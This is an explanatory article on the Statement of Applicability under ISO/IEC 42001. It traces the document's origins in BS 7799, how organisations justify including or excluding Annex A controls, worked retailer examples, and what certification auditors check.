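# The Statement of Applicability in ISO/IEC 42001 AI management systems

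## What the Statement of Applicability is and where it came from

A Statement of Applicability (SoA) is a document that lists the controls an organisation has judged necessary to manage its risks, with a reason for each control included or left out. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a policy, a test or a technical safeguard. British standards-writers developed the SoA for information security around 2000. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing artificial intelligence, has also required one since December 2023. Organisations can be certified against this standard.

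### Management-system standards and their certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for an organisation rather than for a product that a laboratory can test. The organisation must have policies and objectives, run processes to achieve them, check the results and correct what goes wrong. Together these form its AI management system (AIMS), which covers the AI it develops, provides or uses.

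Eloff and von Solms (2000), in *Information Security*, made the same distinction between evaluating products and evaluating processes. Their example of process evaluation was BS 7799, the British security standard from which the SoA descends. They thought neither kind was sufficient alone. If two companies followed BS 7799 identically but only one used independently tested products, that company would be more secure, and a process assessment would miss the difference. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is a process evaluation. It covers how an organisation governs its AI and does not certify that any individual model is safe.

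The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard, which experts from national standards bodies draft in committee, but they do not certify anyone. An organisation that wants a certificate, called the client, hires a certification body, an independent firm that audits the management system and decides whether to issue one. An accreditation body checks and approves the certification bodies. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which had approved six firms to certify against BS 7799 by September 2000, according to *Toward Standardization of Information Security* (Stacey, 2000). One of the six was an arm of the British Standards Institution (BSI), which had published BS 7799.

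Certification bodies have their own requirements. For information security, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2007) set these out, mainly to support the bodies' accreditation.

### The definition in ISO/IEC 42001

The full title of ISO/IEC 42001 is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services, so a law firm that uses a chatbot and a laboratory that trains one can both seek certification. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, under headings shared with other ISO management standards: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The SoA falls under planning, in clause 6.1.3 on risk treatment, where an organisation chooses how to respond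 to the risks it has assessed.

Four annexes follow. Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine areas in four pages, and Annex B explains how to implement them in about twenty-five. Annex C suggests possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D discusses use in particular sectors. Annexes A and B are normative, which in standards language means that they form part of the requirements. Annexes C and D are informative, so they only help the reader.

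The 38 controls in Annex A are optional, but clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to compare its own controls with the annex and justify what it leaves out. An organisation could reject a dozen of the controls for sound reasons and still conform, but not if it skipped the comparison. The older security standard worked in the same way. SIST's *Information security management* (2003), the Slovenian edition of the British BS 7799-2:2002, also has a normative Annex A. Its users could exclude a control if they justified the exclusion and showed that accountable people had accepted the associated risks, but they could not exclude anything in the clauses on running the management system.

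Entry 3.26 of ISO/IEC 42001 defines the Statement of Applicability (SoA) as "documentation of all necessary controls and justification for inclusion or exclusion of controls". Two notes follow the definition. The cross-reference beside "controls" points to entry 3.23, which defines information security, instead of entry 3.21, which defines control. This looks like an editing slip.

Under Note 1, an organisation may need fewer controls than Annex A contains, or it may add its own. A company that only buys finished AI tools might have little use for some controls on development. A hospital might add a rule that a radiologist reads every scan before seeing the software's result.

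Note 2 is stricter. The organisation must document all the risks it has identified, and those risks and the controls that address them "shall be reflected in the statement of applicability". The standard does not define "reflected". Read literally, this means a reader of the SoA should be able to trace every identified risk, perhaps including those that management accepted without adding a control. A column of reference numbers pointing to the organisation's list of risks would probably be enough.

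Neither note requires evidence that a control works. ISO/IEC's entry for "control" includes a warning that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. An SoA can therefore give a good reason for including a control that does very little.

### From BS 7799 to ISO/IEC 27001

BS 7799 began as a code of practice, a collection of advice. Companies such as BT, Shell, Unilever and Marks and Spencer helped to write it, with encouragement from Britain's trade ministry. BSI published it on 15 February 1995, according to the catalogue entry for *Information security management* (1995). The code had ten sections and marked some controls as "key". Stacey lists ten of these, including a written security policy, virus protection, control of software copying and periodic compliance reviews.

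In *Code of Practice*, Kwok and Longley (1997) described how a security officer could first measure the organisation against the code's baseline and only then consider a risk analysis for whatever needed more protection. They called the baseline check "a replacement, or at least a deferment" of the risk analysis that normally came first. This was attractive because a substantial study by consultants usually cost more than an average security manager could spend.

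A common baseline does not account for differences in organisations' risks. After objections from users and academics, the revised code dropped the key controls and left each organisation to select controls according to its own risks and objectives. This change probably dates from 1999, although histories often give 1998. BSI's catalogue shows the 1995 code in force until 15 May 1999. Ranger's *BSI brings IT security standard up to date* reported a complete overhaul of the standard following the Melissa and CIH viruses, four years after the last revision.

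Certification was awkward when companies could choose their own controls. An auditor cannot easily pass or fail a company on advice, and if companies may omit some controls and add others, the auditor also has to know which ones to look for. The Dutch set up the first certification scheme in early 1997, with an advanced level that allowed for safeguards outside the code. A British scheme called c:cure was available from that April, according to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*.

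BSI then wrote a second part of the standard for auditors to use. The catalogue entry for BSI's *Information security management* (1998) dates the first edition of BS 7799-2 to 15 February 1998. The first edition was 14 pages long and set out requirements for a management system, followed by detailed controls under ten headings. The publisher's abstract of BSI's *Information security management Specification for information security management systems* (1998) describes it as the basis for assessing conformity to the elements of best practice "relevant to the particular organization or system".

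That phrase contains the idea of the SoA, though the name is harder to date. The 1998 table of contents has a heading for establishing a management framework but none for a Statement of Applicability, so the text under that heading may or may not have used the term. The 2002 edition, in the text that SIST reproduced, requires the organisation to document its selected controls and the reasons for them in a Statement of Applicability, and to record the exclusion of any control in Annex A. It is safest to say that the SoA became part of the standard between 1998 and 2002.

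The SoA allowed one certifiable standard to serve organisations with very different risks. The requirements for the management system were the same for every client, and the SoA set out which controls an auditor would examine at that client. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore operate quite different controls, so a customer who wants to compare them has to read both SoAs.

ISO narrowly rejected the original code in 1996 and published a later version as ISO/IEC 17799 in December 2000. BS 7799-2, the part that required an SoA, remained a British standard, although companies in Sweden, Japan, India and elsewhere used it. In October 2005 it became ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard still in force.

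Few companies had sought certificates by then. For *Information Security Standards*, Ezingeard and Birchall interviewed people at 18 British companies, which they estimated to be about a fifth of those certified in the country, although two of the 18 had no certificate. Ten named competitive advantage as a main motive, and only one named regulation. One interviewee thought most of his customers would not know what the standard meant. These answers suggest that the certificate had commercial value even with buyers who could not have judged the list of controls behind it.

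Humphries (2024), in *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, counts more than 500,000 organisations that have received certificates over 25 years. Auditors and compliance staff therefore already knew the Statement of Applicability well when ISO/IEC 42001 adopted it.

### A menu or a cross-check

Information-security practitioners have long disagreed about how an organisation should use the reference list of controls in the annex. Some go through the list and mark each control as applicable or not. Others first work out which controls the organisation's risks call for, then check the annex for any they missed.

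The reading of Annex A as a menu has a basis in the 2002 text from SIST, which says controls "shall be selected from Annex A" and notes that users may select additional ones. Official guidance has continued this approach. *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, from Australia's employment department (DEWR), describes the SoA as a complete list of "candidate" controls that the organisation considers and marks "applicable" or "not applicable". Candidates can also come from other sources, such as the Australian government's security manual.

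The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 reversed the order. Its clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to determine all necessary controls, from any source, and then compare them with Annex A to verify that it has omitted none. A practitioner's blog post, *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)*, therefore calls the annex a completeness test. The post also points out that the 2013 notes describe the annex as both "comprehensive" and "not exhaustive", a contradiction that prolonged the argument. The wording planned for the 2022 edition, "a list of possible information security controls", removed the contradiction, although "possible" may again suggest that organisations should choose their controls from the list.

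The disagreement affects what may go into the document. DEWR allows an organisation to add controls for reasons other than risk, including contracts, legal duties and marketing. *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* quotes a draft of ISO/IEC 27005, the companion guidance on security risk, that would have forbidden this: "Only controls identified in the risk assessment can be included in the SOA." DEWR also considers the Statement the central document of information security in an organisation, while the blog post treats it as supplementary evidence that staff can write up once they have assessed the risks and chosen the controls.

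The cross-check reading fits ISO/IEC 42001 better. Entry 3.26 uses the word "necessary" for controls, and under Note 1 some organisations are expected to go beyond the annex. The order of work also matters more in AI than the wording suggests. Someone who starts from a list of 38 controls will tend to think about the risks those controls address, and may never notice a risk the list doesn't cover. The finished SoA can look the same whichever order the organisation used, so an outsider who sees only that document may be unable to tell.

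### Three documents it is confused with

People often mistake the SoA for the risk register, the risk treatment plan or the scope statement. The example of an invented lender that uses a model to score loan applications shows how the four differ.

| Document | What it records | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | The activities, units and AI systems inside the management system | Consumer lending in two countries, including the scoring model |
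| Risk register | Each risk, with its assessed likelihood and consequences | The model may reject creditworthy applicants from some districts too often |
| Statement of Applicability | Each necessary control and the reason for it; each exclusion and the reason for that | Testing of error rates by district: necessary, because of the risk above |
| Risk treatment plan | The actions that put the chosen controls in place, with responsibilities and priorities | The head of data science builds the test by March |

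The SIST edition of the 2002 British standard already listed the scope, a risk assessment report, a risk treatment plan and the SoA as separate items of required documentation. Under Note 2 of entry 3.26, the SoA must reflect every identified risk, so it overlaps with the risk register. It still does not replace the register, where the lender explains how likely it thinks the unfair rejections are and how much harm they would do.

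People confuse the SoA with the treatment plan for a different reason. Information-security SoAs state whether the organisation has implemented each control, and DEWR suggests adding short descriptions of procedures to save writing separate documents, so an SoA can start to resemble a plan. The difference is clearest when a necessary control does not yet exist. The lender can list its district test in the SoA before anyone has built it, and the treatment plan then names the person who must build it.

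The scope statement comes before the other three and limits them all. Under clause 4.3 the organisation determines the boundaries of its AIMS and documents them. If the lender included the scoring model in its scope but left out the chatbot that answers customers' questions about debt, its SoA could be thorough and well argued and still contain nothing about the chatbot.

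## How an organisation decides which AI controls to include or exclude

Once an organisation has set the scope of its AI management system, it assesses the risks within it and then follows the seven risk treatment steps in clause 6.1.3. The sixth step produces the SoA. The organisation makes most of the judgements itself: how much risk is acceptable, which controls it needs, and what counts as a good reason to leave one out.

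For example, a retailer might buy a chatbot to answer customers' questions and build its own model to screen job applicants' CVs.

### Roles, risk criteria and assessments

Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to determine its role with respect to its AI systems. A producer designs and develops AI, a provider offers AI products or services to others, and a customer uses what someone else supplies. The retailer is a customer for its chatbot and a producer for its CV model. According to a note to the clause, these roles can determine which controls apply and to what extent. Auditors must also identify the role, according to *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025), which the certification body ISOQAR wrote for its clients.

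Gierl (2026), in *ISO 42001*, an article from the certification body Schellman, describes how an organisation's role affects which AI risks it examines. Firms that build AI look mainly at the system itself, including biased algorithms, the origin of the training data and any decline in performance over time. Firms that use someone else's AI look at how they use it and at risks such as staff trusting its outputs too much or the supplier disclosing too little about how it works.

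The organisation also sets risk criteria, which are its rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Clause 6.1.1 requires these criteria but doesn't specify thresholds, so an organisation can set a high threshold and accept more risk.

It then assesses each risk. Clause 6.1.2 requires it to consider the consequences for the organisation, for individuals and for societies, and the realistic likelihood "where applicable". It works out a level of risk, compares that with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management system — Requirements* (2022), the current edition of ISO/IEC 27001, covers a narrower set of risks, those to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The retailer's CV model could reject good applicants unfairly for years without compromising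 any of the three.

The AI system impact assessment is separate and falls under clause 6.1.4. It covers what an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and societies in the setting and jurisdictions where the system runs. The organisation must consider the results in its risk assessment, so a harm that affects only people outside the organisation can still lead to a new control.

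### The seven steps of clause 6.1.3

The organisation first selects treatment options for its risks. The clause does not list any, but Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) gives the traditional four: accept the risk, avoid it, mitigate it or transfer it to someone else.

In step (b) the organisation determines all the controls it needs to carry out its chosen risk treatment options, and compares them with Annex A to verify that it has not omitted any necessary ones. In step (c) it considers the Annex A controls relevant to those options, and in step (d) it identifies any further controls that the annex lacks. These steps overlap considerably. In practice, the organisation checks whether it has missed any necessary controls and whether it needs any that Annex A does not contain. A note to the clause says the organisation "can select an appropriate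 set" of controls from the annex, which gives some support to people who treat Annex A as a list to choose from.

Step (e) is to consider the guidance in Annex B. Organisations must do this because the annex is normative, but the guidance uses "should", and they may modify it or replace it with their own way of implementing a control. They need not explain in the SoA which parts they did not follow.

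The difference matters because the controls are short. A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. Annex B lists eight functions for that process, including anonymity or confidentiality, qualified staff and protection from reprisals. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis*, a checklist for companies preparing for certification, gives a "plain English description" of each control that consists largely of the Annex B guidance. A company that relied on the checklist alone could easily mistake the guidance for the minimum requirement.

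Step (f) produces the SoA, and step (g) produces the risk treatment plan.

Designated management must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. The clause does not mention separate approval of the SoA, though the general document rules in clause 7.5.2 require appropriate review and approval. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the decision belongs to "risk owners", the people responsible for particular risks. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation choose which managers decide, so one committee could approve everything, including risks its members know little about.

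The organisation must also communicate the necessary controls internally and make them available to interested parties "as appropriate". It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and applies clause 6.1.3 to any new risk that needs treatment. An SoA that never changes while the organisation keeps adding AI systems is probably out of date.

### The nine areas of Annex A

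The 38 controls are unevenly spread. The life cycle of AI systems has nine, and internal organisation has two.

| Area | Controls | One example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies related to AI | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals (A.2.4) |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns (A.3.3) |
| A.4 Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data that the AI system uses (A.4.3) |
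| A.5 Assessing impacts of AI systems | 4 | Assess and document effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4) |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Decide when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use (A.6.2.8) |
| A.7 Data for AI systems | 5 | Define a process for recording where data came from (A.7.5) |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts (A.8.3) |
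| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Ensure that people use the system as intended (A.9.4) |
| A.10 Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Check that suppliers' products fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI (A.10.3) |

Many of these controls require the organisation to define or document something but do not specify the content. For example, A.6.2.4 requires it to define measures for testing an AI system and criteria for using them. Annex A sets no pass mark, so the retailer could meet the wording with either a demanding or an easy test of its CV model.

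Annex A also has no separate control for human oversight of AI decisions. The subject appears only in the Annex B guidance, for instance under A.9.3, which suggests, among other measures, human reviewers with authority to override the system. Gierl nevertheless cites "Human oversight (A.8.4)" as a control that auditors examine closely. In the standard, A.8.4 is a plan for telling users about incidents. The article misnumbers several other areas too, so an organisation that copied its numbering into its SoA would justify the wrong controls. Its counts for the nine areas add up to 27 controls, although it gives the correct total of 38.

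### Reasons for leaving a control out

Clause 6.1.3 gives two grounds for excluding a control. The first is that the organisation did not judge the control necessary in its risk assessment. The second is that the applicable external requirements, such as laws and contracts, either do not call for it or allow an exception. The clause introduces these grounds with the words "can include", so an organisation may have other reasons.

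The text joins the two grounds with "and", which leaves it unclear whether one is enough to exclude a control. If the retailer's risk assessment found no need for event logs but a law required them, treating one ground as enough would let the retailer exclude the control and break the law. Clause 5.2 also requires the AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so it is safer to check both grounds every time.

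The standard does not forbid excluding a control because of its cost, but an organisation cannot call a control necessary and then exclude it as too expensive. It would have to treat the risk in another way or have management accept a higher residual risk.

An exclusion can cover all of an organisation's AI systems or only some of them. Annex A groups its controls under control objectives, short statements of what the controls should achieve. A note to clause 6.1.3 allows the organisation to exclude an objective "in general or for specific AI systems". The retailer could exclude the objective on responsible design and development for its chatbot and keep it for the CV model. A firm that develops no AI at all could exclude that objective entirely. An organisation with several systems therefore needs more than a single yes-or-no column in its SoA to record which systems each exclusion covers.

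An organisation that excludes all four impact-assessment controls in A.5 must still assess impacts to conform to the standard. Clause 6.1.3 permits the exclusion of controls, but clause 6.1.4 separately requires a process for assessing impacts, and clause 8.4 requires the organisation to carry out the assessments and keep the results. ISO/IEC 27001 expressly forbids organisations that claim conformity from excluding any requirement in clauses 4 to 10. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such sentence, which may encourage companies to treat impact assessment as optional because the Annex A controls are, but nothing in it makes clause 6.1.4 optional.

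Excluding A.5 would achieve very little because A.5.2 almost repeats clause 6.1.4. The company would avoid only some added details, such as assessing impacts throughout a system's life cycle and defining how long to keep the results. Other controls also overlap with the clauses. A company that excluded A.2.2, on documenting an AI policy, would still need a documented policy under clause 5.2.

### Whether the SoA must say that controls are in place

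Besides the controls and their justifications, the SoA in ISO/IEC 27001 must include "whether the necessary controls are implemented or not". Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent requirement, so an AI SoA can conform without showing which controls have been implemented.

Clause 8.1 still requires the organisation to implement the controls related to operation and monitor their effectiveness, and clause 8.3 requires it to implement the treatment plan and verify that the plan is effective. Clause 8.3 of the security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, is less strict and requires only that the organisation implement the plan. Evidence of implementation belongs in records other than the Statement of Applicability.

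Online guides often describe these requirements inaccurately. According to ISMS.online's *Statement of Applicability*, a page from a compliance-software company, the SoA "is required to document" how the organisation implements its controls and how effective they are, but Clause 6.1.3 requires neither. Gierl wrongly presents the freedom to select controls and justify exclusions as a difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard, which also allows this.

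Many organisations choose to include implementation status in their SoA. Aona's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template* has columns for status, evidence and owner, and says that "in progress" is an acceptable entry. The German software company SAP describes its *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability* as an outline of the controls and policies "implemented" within its AI management system. The extra columns are sensible because a customer who reads an SoA will usually want to know whether the controls exist. They are optional, however, so a customer cannot assume that every AI SoA will have them.

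### A worked example

The fictional retailer scores each risk's likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. It must treat any risk that scores 10 or more, and management may accept any risk that scores lower.

The retailer's first risk is that the CV model, which was trained on past hiring decisions, marks down applicants who have taken career breaks. Staff put the likelihood at 4. They first rate the consequence at 2, because the retailer would lose only a few good recruits, and the score of 8 falls below the threshold. The impact assessment shows that suitable applicants could lose the chance of a job at any of the retailer's shops. Clause 6.1.2 requires the retailer to consider consequences for individuals, so it raises the consequence to 4. The score rises to 16, and the retailer has to treat the risk.

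The second risk is that the chatbot gives customers the wrong deadline for returning goods. The likelihood is 3, and the consequence is 2 because shop staff can correct most mistakes. Management accepts the risk, which has a score of 6.

Five rows from the retailer's draft SoA might read as follows.

| Control | AI system | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | CV model | Included | Career-break risk (16): compare rejection rates for applicants with and without breaks before each release |
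| A.10.3 Suppliers | Chatbot | Included | Returns-deadline risk (6, accepted): the score assumes that the supplier corrects wrong answers quickly |
| A.6.2.3 Documentation of design and development | Chatbot | Excluded | The supplier designs and develops the chatbot; the risk assessment found no need for the retailer to document this work, and no law or contract requires it to |
| A.8.3 External reporting | CV model | Excluded | No applicant has complained about the model |
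| R.1 Recruiter reads every CV that the model would reject (retailer's own control) | CV model | Included | Career-break risk (16): testing average rates can miss unfair individual decisions |

An accepted risk may still need a row in the Statement of Applicability. The supplier control is an example, because the retailer needs the supplier's corrections to keep the risk score at 6.

The exclusion of A.6.2.3 is sound because it is based on the retailer's role as a customer, addresses both grounds in clause 6.1.3 and applies only to the chatbot. The retailer still needs the control for the CV model it built itself.

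The retailer's justification for excluding A.8.3 is weak. Applicants have no channel for complaints and may not know that a model screened them, so the absence of complaints is not evidence that the model treats them fairly. The retailer's own risk assessment also supports including the control, because reports from rejected applicants could reveal the problem scored at 16. The retailer should include the control or show that another measure serves the same purpose.

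R.1 is the control that is not in Annex A. The retailer could have followed the suggestion in Annex B and treated the recruiter's review as part of A.9.3. A separate row is better because it commits the retailer to a specific task that someone can check.

With the tests and the recruiter's review in place, staff expect the likelihood of the career-break risk to fall from 4 to 2. The residual score would be 8, which management may accept. The treatment plan names the people responsible for building the test and training the recruiters, with a date for each task. The score of 8 is only a forecast until the controls are running. If busy recruiters accepted the model's output without checking it, the true score could stay close to 16. The choice of controls also depends on the threshold. If the retailer had set it at 20, management could have accepted both risks without adding any controls.

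### StackAware, which applied every control

Unlike the retailer, StackAware, a small firm that helps other companies manage AI risk, applied every control in Annex A. Schellman, which certified StackAware, published an account of the process that the two companies wrote together. Both sell services connected with the standard, so the account is partly advertising, but it gives unusually specific examples of treatment decisions.

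StackAware relied on OpenAI's models. To mitigate the risk that these models would repeat its sensitive information to other users, it required staff to opt out of training wherever possible and used a version of ChatGPT that did not train on their inputs. It transferred some of the risk of copyright lawsuits to OpenAI through the indemnity in OpenAI's terms. It counted model collapse, the deterioration of a model trained on AI-generated material, as a risk it had avoided because it did not train GPT-4. That label is generous, since OpenAI could still have caused the problem, and StackAware accepted that remaining risk.

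The impact assessment was uneven. For Whisper, an OpenAI tool that turns speech into text, it listed the risk that fraudsters might mimic the voices of government officials, even though Whisper does not generate voices.

Beyond Annex A, StackAware added a vulnerability disclosure policy, which invites ethical hackers to report flaws in its networks and AI systems confidentially. Applying all 38 controls spared it from having to justify any exclusions, and the experience was probably useful for a firm that advises others on AI governance. For most small firms, applying every control would mean a lot of extra work. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27001 Custom controls* (2025), a consultancy's guide to the security standard, auditors may check how an organisation manages any Annex A control it has declared necessary. A firm that buys all its AI could end up maintaining development procedures that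 it never uses.

The full set of controls did not remove StackAware's dependence on its supplier, OpenAI. After a breach at OpenAI in early 2023, StackAware recognised that its data could leak to another OpenAI customer. It judged that it had too little bargaining power to obtain a separate installation, and accepted the risk.

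## What auditors check and what the certificate covers

An organisation that wants a certificate submits its SoA to a certification body. The auditors compare the SoA with the organisation's risks, its scope and the AI it actually uses. They test the organisation's choice of controls but do not choose the controls themselves, and the rules forbid them to recommend specific solutions.

The rules come from two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) reproduces most of the text of both. NABCB, India's accreditation body, uses this checklist to review certification bodies.

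### The three-year cycle

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents, including the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the SoA. They check whether the design of the AIMS meets the standard and whether the client is ready for stage 2. This stage takes one or two days, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), an article from the certification body Schellman. The auditors report any problems as "areas of concern", and the client usually has 4 to 12 weeks to fix them before stage 2.

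In Stage 2, auditors test whether the system operates. They interview staff, watch processes and examine records, and they must confirm that the client follows its own policies and procedures. According to Tamura, the stage takes from three to more than nine days and covers every Annex A control that the client has included. Someone at the certification body who did not carry out the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

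The certificate lasts three years. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. They take about a third as long as the initial audit, and auditors often check only a sample of controls. Every surveillance audit must cover complaints, internal audits, changes and the nonconformities from the previous visit. A control that is in neither surveillance sample could go unchecked until the recertification audit, which takes place in the third year before the certificate expires.

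The SoA will probably change between audits, since certified companies add AI systems and replace models. They must report major changes to the management system without delay, and each surveillance report must record the version of the SoA. An auditor can then compare two versions and ask why a control was removed.

### Tracing one control and one exclusion

Suppose auditors arrive for stage 2 at the fictional retailer, which built its own model to screen CVs and bought a chatbot. One row of its SoA includes control A.6.2.4, verification and validation, and there the retailer promises to compare rejection rates for applicants with and without career breaks before each release of the CV model.

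The row cites the career-break risk, so the auditor finds that risk in the register and checks that its score of 16 reflects the impact assessment. The treatment plan should name the person who built the test and give a date. The auditor then asks for the test results for, say, three releases. Each result should predate the release and refer to the version of the model that went live. If the gap between the two groups was too large, staff should also have recorded what they did about it. A data scientist might say in an interview that the team skips the test for small updates, which the SoA would not show.

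The retailer's own control, R.1, requires a recruiter to read every CV that the model would reject. To check this, the auditor could sit with a recruiter for an hour and then look at the system's logs. If the logs show one person confirming 200 rejections in ten minutes, that person is not reading the CVs.

The auditor checks whether the stated reason for each exclusion holds. The retailer excluded A.6.2.3, which covers documenting design and development, for the chatbot because the supplier develops it. The auditor checks that the retailer found no need for the control in its risk assessment, that no law or contract requires it, and that the scope accurately describes the chatbot as it is actually used. If the customer-service team has since trained the supplier's model on the retailer's own emails, the retailer now does some development itself, so its reason no longer holds even though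 the SoA would look the same.

The auditor can see without a site visit that the exclusion of A.8.3, on external reporting, conflicts with the retailer's own risk assessment. The auditor can record the conflict but cannot advise the retailer on what kind of complaints channel to set up.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, one objective of every audit is to ensure that the client, "based on the risk assessment, has identified the necessary controls". Auditors therefore have to form their own view of which controls the client needs, not just check that each row contains a reason. They can express that view only by showing where the client's reasoning or evidence fails.

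### What counts as a nonconformity

Auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. They cannot raise one merely because they would have managed the risk differently. The examples below show how this might work at the retailer.

| What the auditor finds | Requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 | Nonconformity? |
|---|---|---|
| The SoA leaves out the five data controls in A.7 and gives no reason | Clause 6.1.3 | Yes |
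| Two of the three sampled releases have no career-break test | Clause 8.1 | Yes, because the control is not operating |
| The retailer added an AI pricing tool within its scope and never assessed the risks | Clause 8.2 | Yes |
| The SoA does not show which controls are in place | None | No |
| Management accepts risks that score below 10, and the auditor would have preferred 6 | None, since clause 6.1.1 sets no threshold | No |

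A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missed test would probably be minor, while a test nobody has ever run could well be major.

The certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity before it grants the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the client's plan for correcting the problem. A newly certified company may therefore have minor nonconformities that it has not yet fixed. These appear in the audit report, which goes to the client, but not on the certificate.

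### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Many of the new rules concern the auditors' competence. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, including at least one year with AI, and must have 24 hours of audit training and recent audit experience. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and the client's technical area. ISO/IEC 42006 defines technical areas by the type of AI, such as computer vision, by its application, such as fraud detection, or by both. A team competent to audit a bank's fraud software might not be competent to audit a hospital's image-reading system.

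One year of AI work is little experience for someone who has to judge whether a test for bias is adequate. A technical expert can advise the audit team but cannot act as an auditor. Lead auditors normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but during a transition period that runs into 2027 they can count three information-security audits instead.

The published edition also has a binding annex on audit time, followed by nine pages of worked examples. In the final draft, the calculation starts from the number of people under the organisation's control who are involved in AI life cycle processes, and is then adjusted for other factors. On that basis, an insurer with 20,000 staff, 60 of whom work on AI, would start from the figure for 60. This is reasonable for most companies, but a small team can run a system that affects millions of people, and the adjustments would then have to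 add the extra audit time needed.

ISO/IEC 42006 mostly tightens existing rules on auditors' independence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits certification bodies from offering any management-system consultancy and from doing internal audits for the clients they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars them from advising these clients on information security, data protection or risk management. They cannot avoid the ban on internal audits by calling the work an "inspection", and they may not outsource the certification audit. They can still teach public courses and check whether a client is ready for its audit, and the clients they audit still pay them.

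Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. It then decides whether it can audit the AIMS adequately without that material. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants access. If it can, the audit may proceed without the material, so a certificate does not prove that auditors saw a model's training data.

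Each scope of certification must have at least one SoA, and the certificate must state which version the certification decision relied on. Certification bodies must also ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to "the AI system" and that the SoA reflects this. This should stop a client from certifying a model's development while leaving out its use, but it is less clear that it would stop a lender from leaving a whole system, such as its debt chatbot, out of scope.

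The same clause contains the sentence "The SoA defines the scope of certification." This is confusing, because clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to determine and document its scope before it selects any controls. The requirement for one SoA per scope also implies that the SoA and the scope are separate. The sensible reading is that the two must match, so a customer who finds a mismatch should ask about it.

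### Automation Anywhere's certificate

Automation Anywhere is a Californian company that sells software for automating office work. Its *Certificate of Registration* (A-LIGN, 2025) cites version 1.2 of its SoA, dated 4 June 2025. A-LIGN made the certification decision on 21 October 2025, and the certificate expires exactly three years later.

The scope covers "All AI based automation software products, service platforms and solutions" that Automation Anywhere delivers to customers. This includes AI agents, the company's own models and outside suppliers' language models accessed through services such as Azure OpenAI and AWS Bedrock. According to a further line, these products run in public cloud environments that the company manages, so a customer who runs the software on its own servers should ask whether the certificate applies. The scope is also limited to what the company delivers to customers.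 If its human-resources department used AI to screen job applicants, that system would apparently be outside the scope, even though the certificate lists human resources among the supporting teams.

The certificate gives the company's roles as "AI Provider and AI User", but the scope refers to homegrown models and to staff who design, develop and test the products. In ISO/IEC 42001's terms, that work also makes the company a producer. The mismatch may just be loose wording, but roles can determine which controls apply. A careful customer would check the SoA to see whether the company included the nine life cycle controls in A.6 for its own models.

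The certificate's scope shows which activities the auditors examined. The certificate does not list the controls they examined there, the exclusions or the reasons, which are in the SoA. The SoA version number on the certificate lets a customer check that it has received the same version. The company may now be using a later one, which is also worth asking for.

A-LIGN also states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, whether or not they are in scope. Every accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should now carry a similar warning, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires a statement that the certificate does not authorise product labelling. The company could truthfully advertise that its AI management system is certified, but advertising "ISO-certified AI agents" would break the rules.

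### Who holds certificates and who can read the SoA

AWS, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Smaller companies sometimes need one to keep a customer. According to Schellman, Microsoft requires certification from suppliers in its security and privacy programme whose AI uses count as high-risk. Law firms and advertising-technology companies have also pursued or considered certification.

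Not every certificate comes from an accredited firm. Schellman recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first certified before the final draft of the standard had come out. An accreditation body watches a certification body carry out a real audit, reviews its procedures and repeats the assessment every year. An unaccredited firm undergoes none of these checks. Certification bodies must now also comply with the AI rules in BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006*, although certificates issued before July 2025 predate them.

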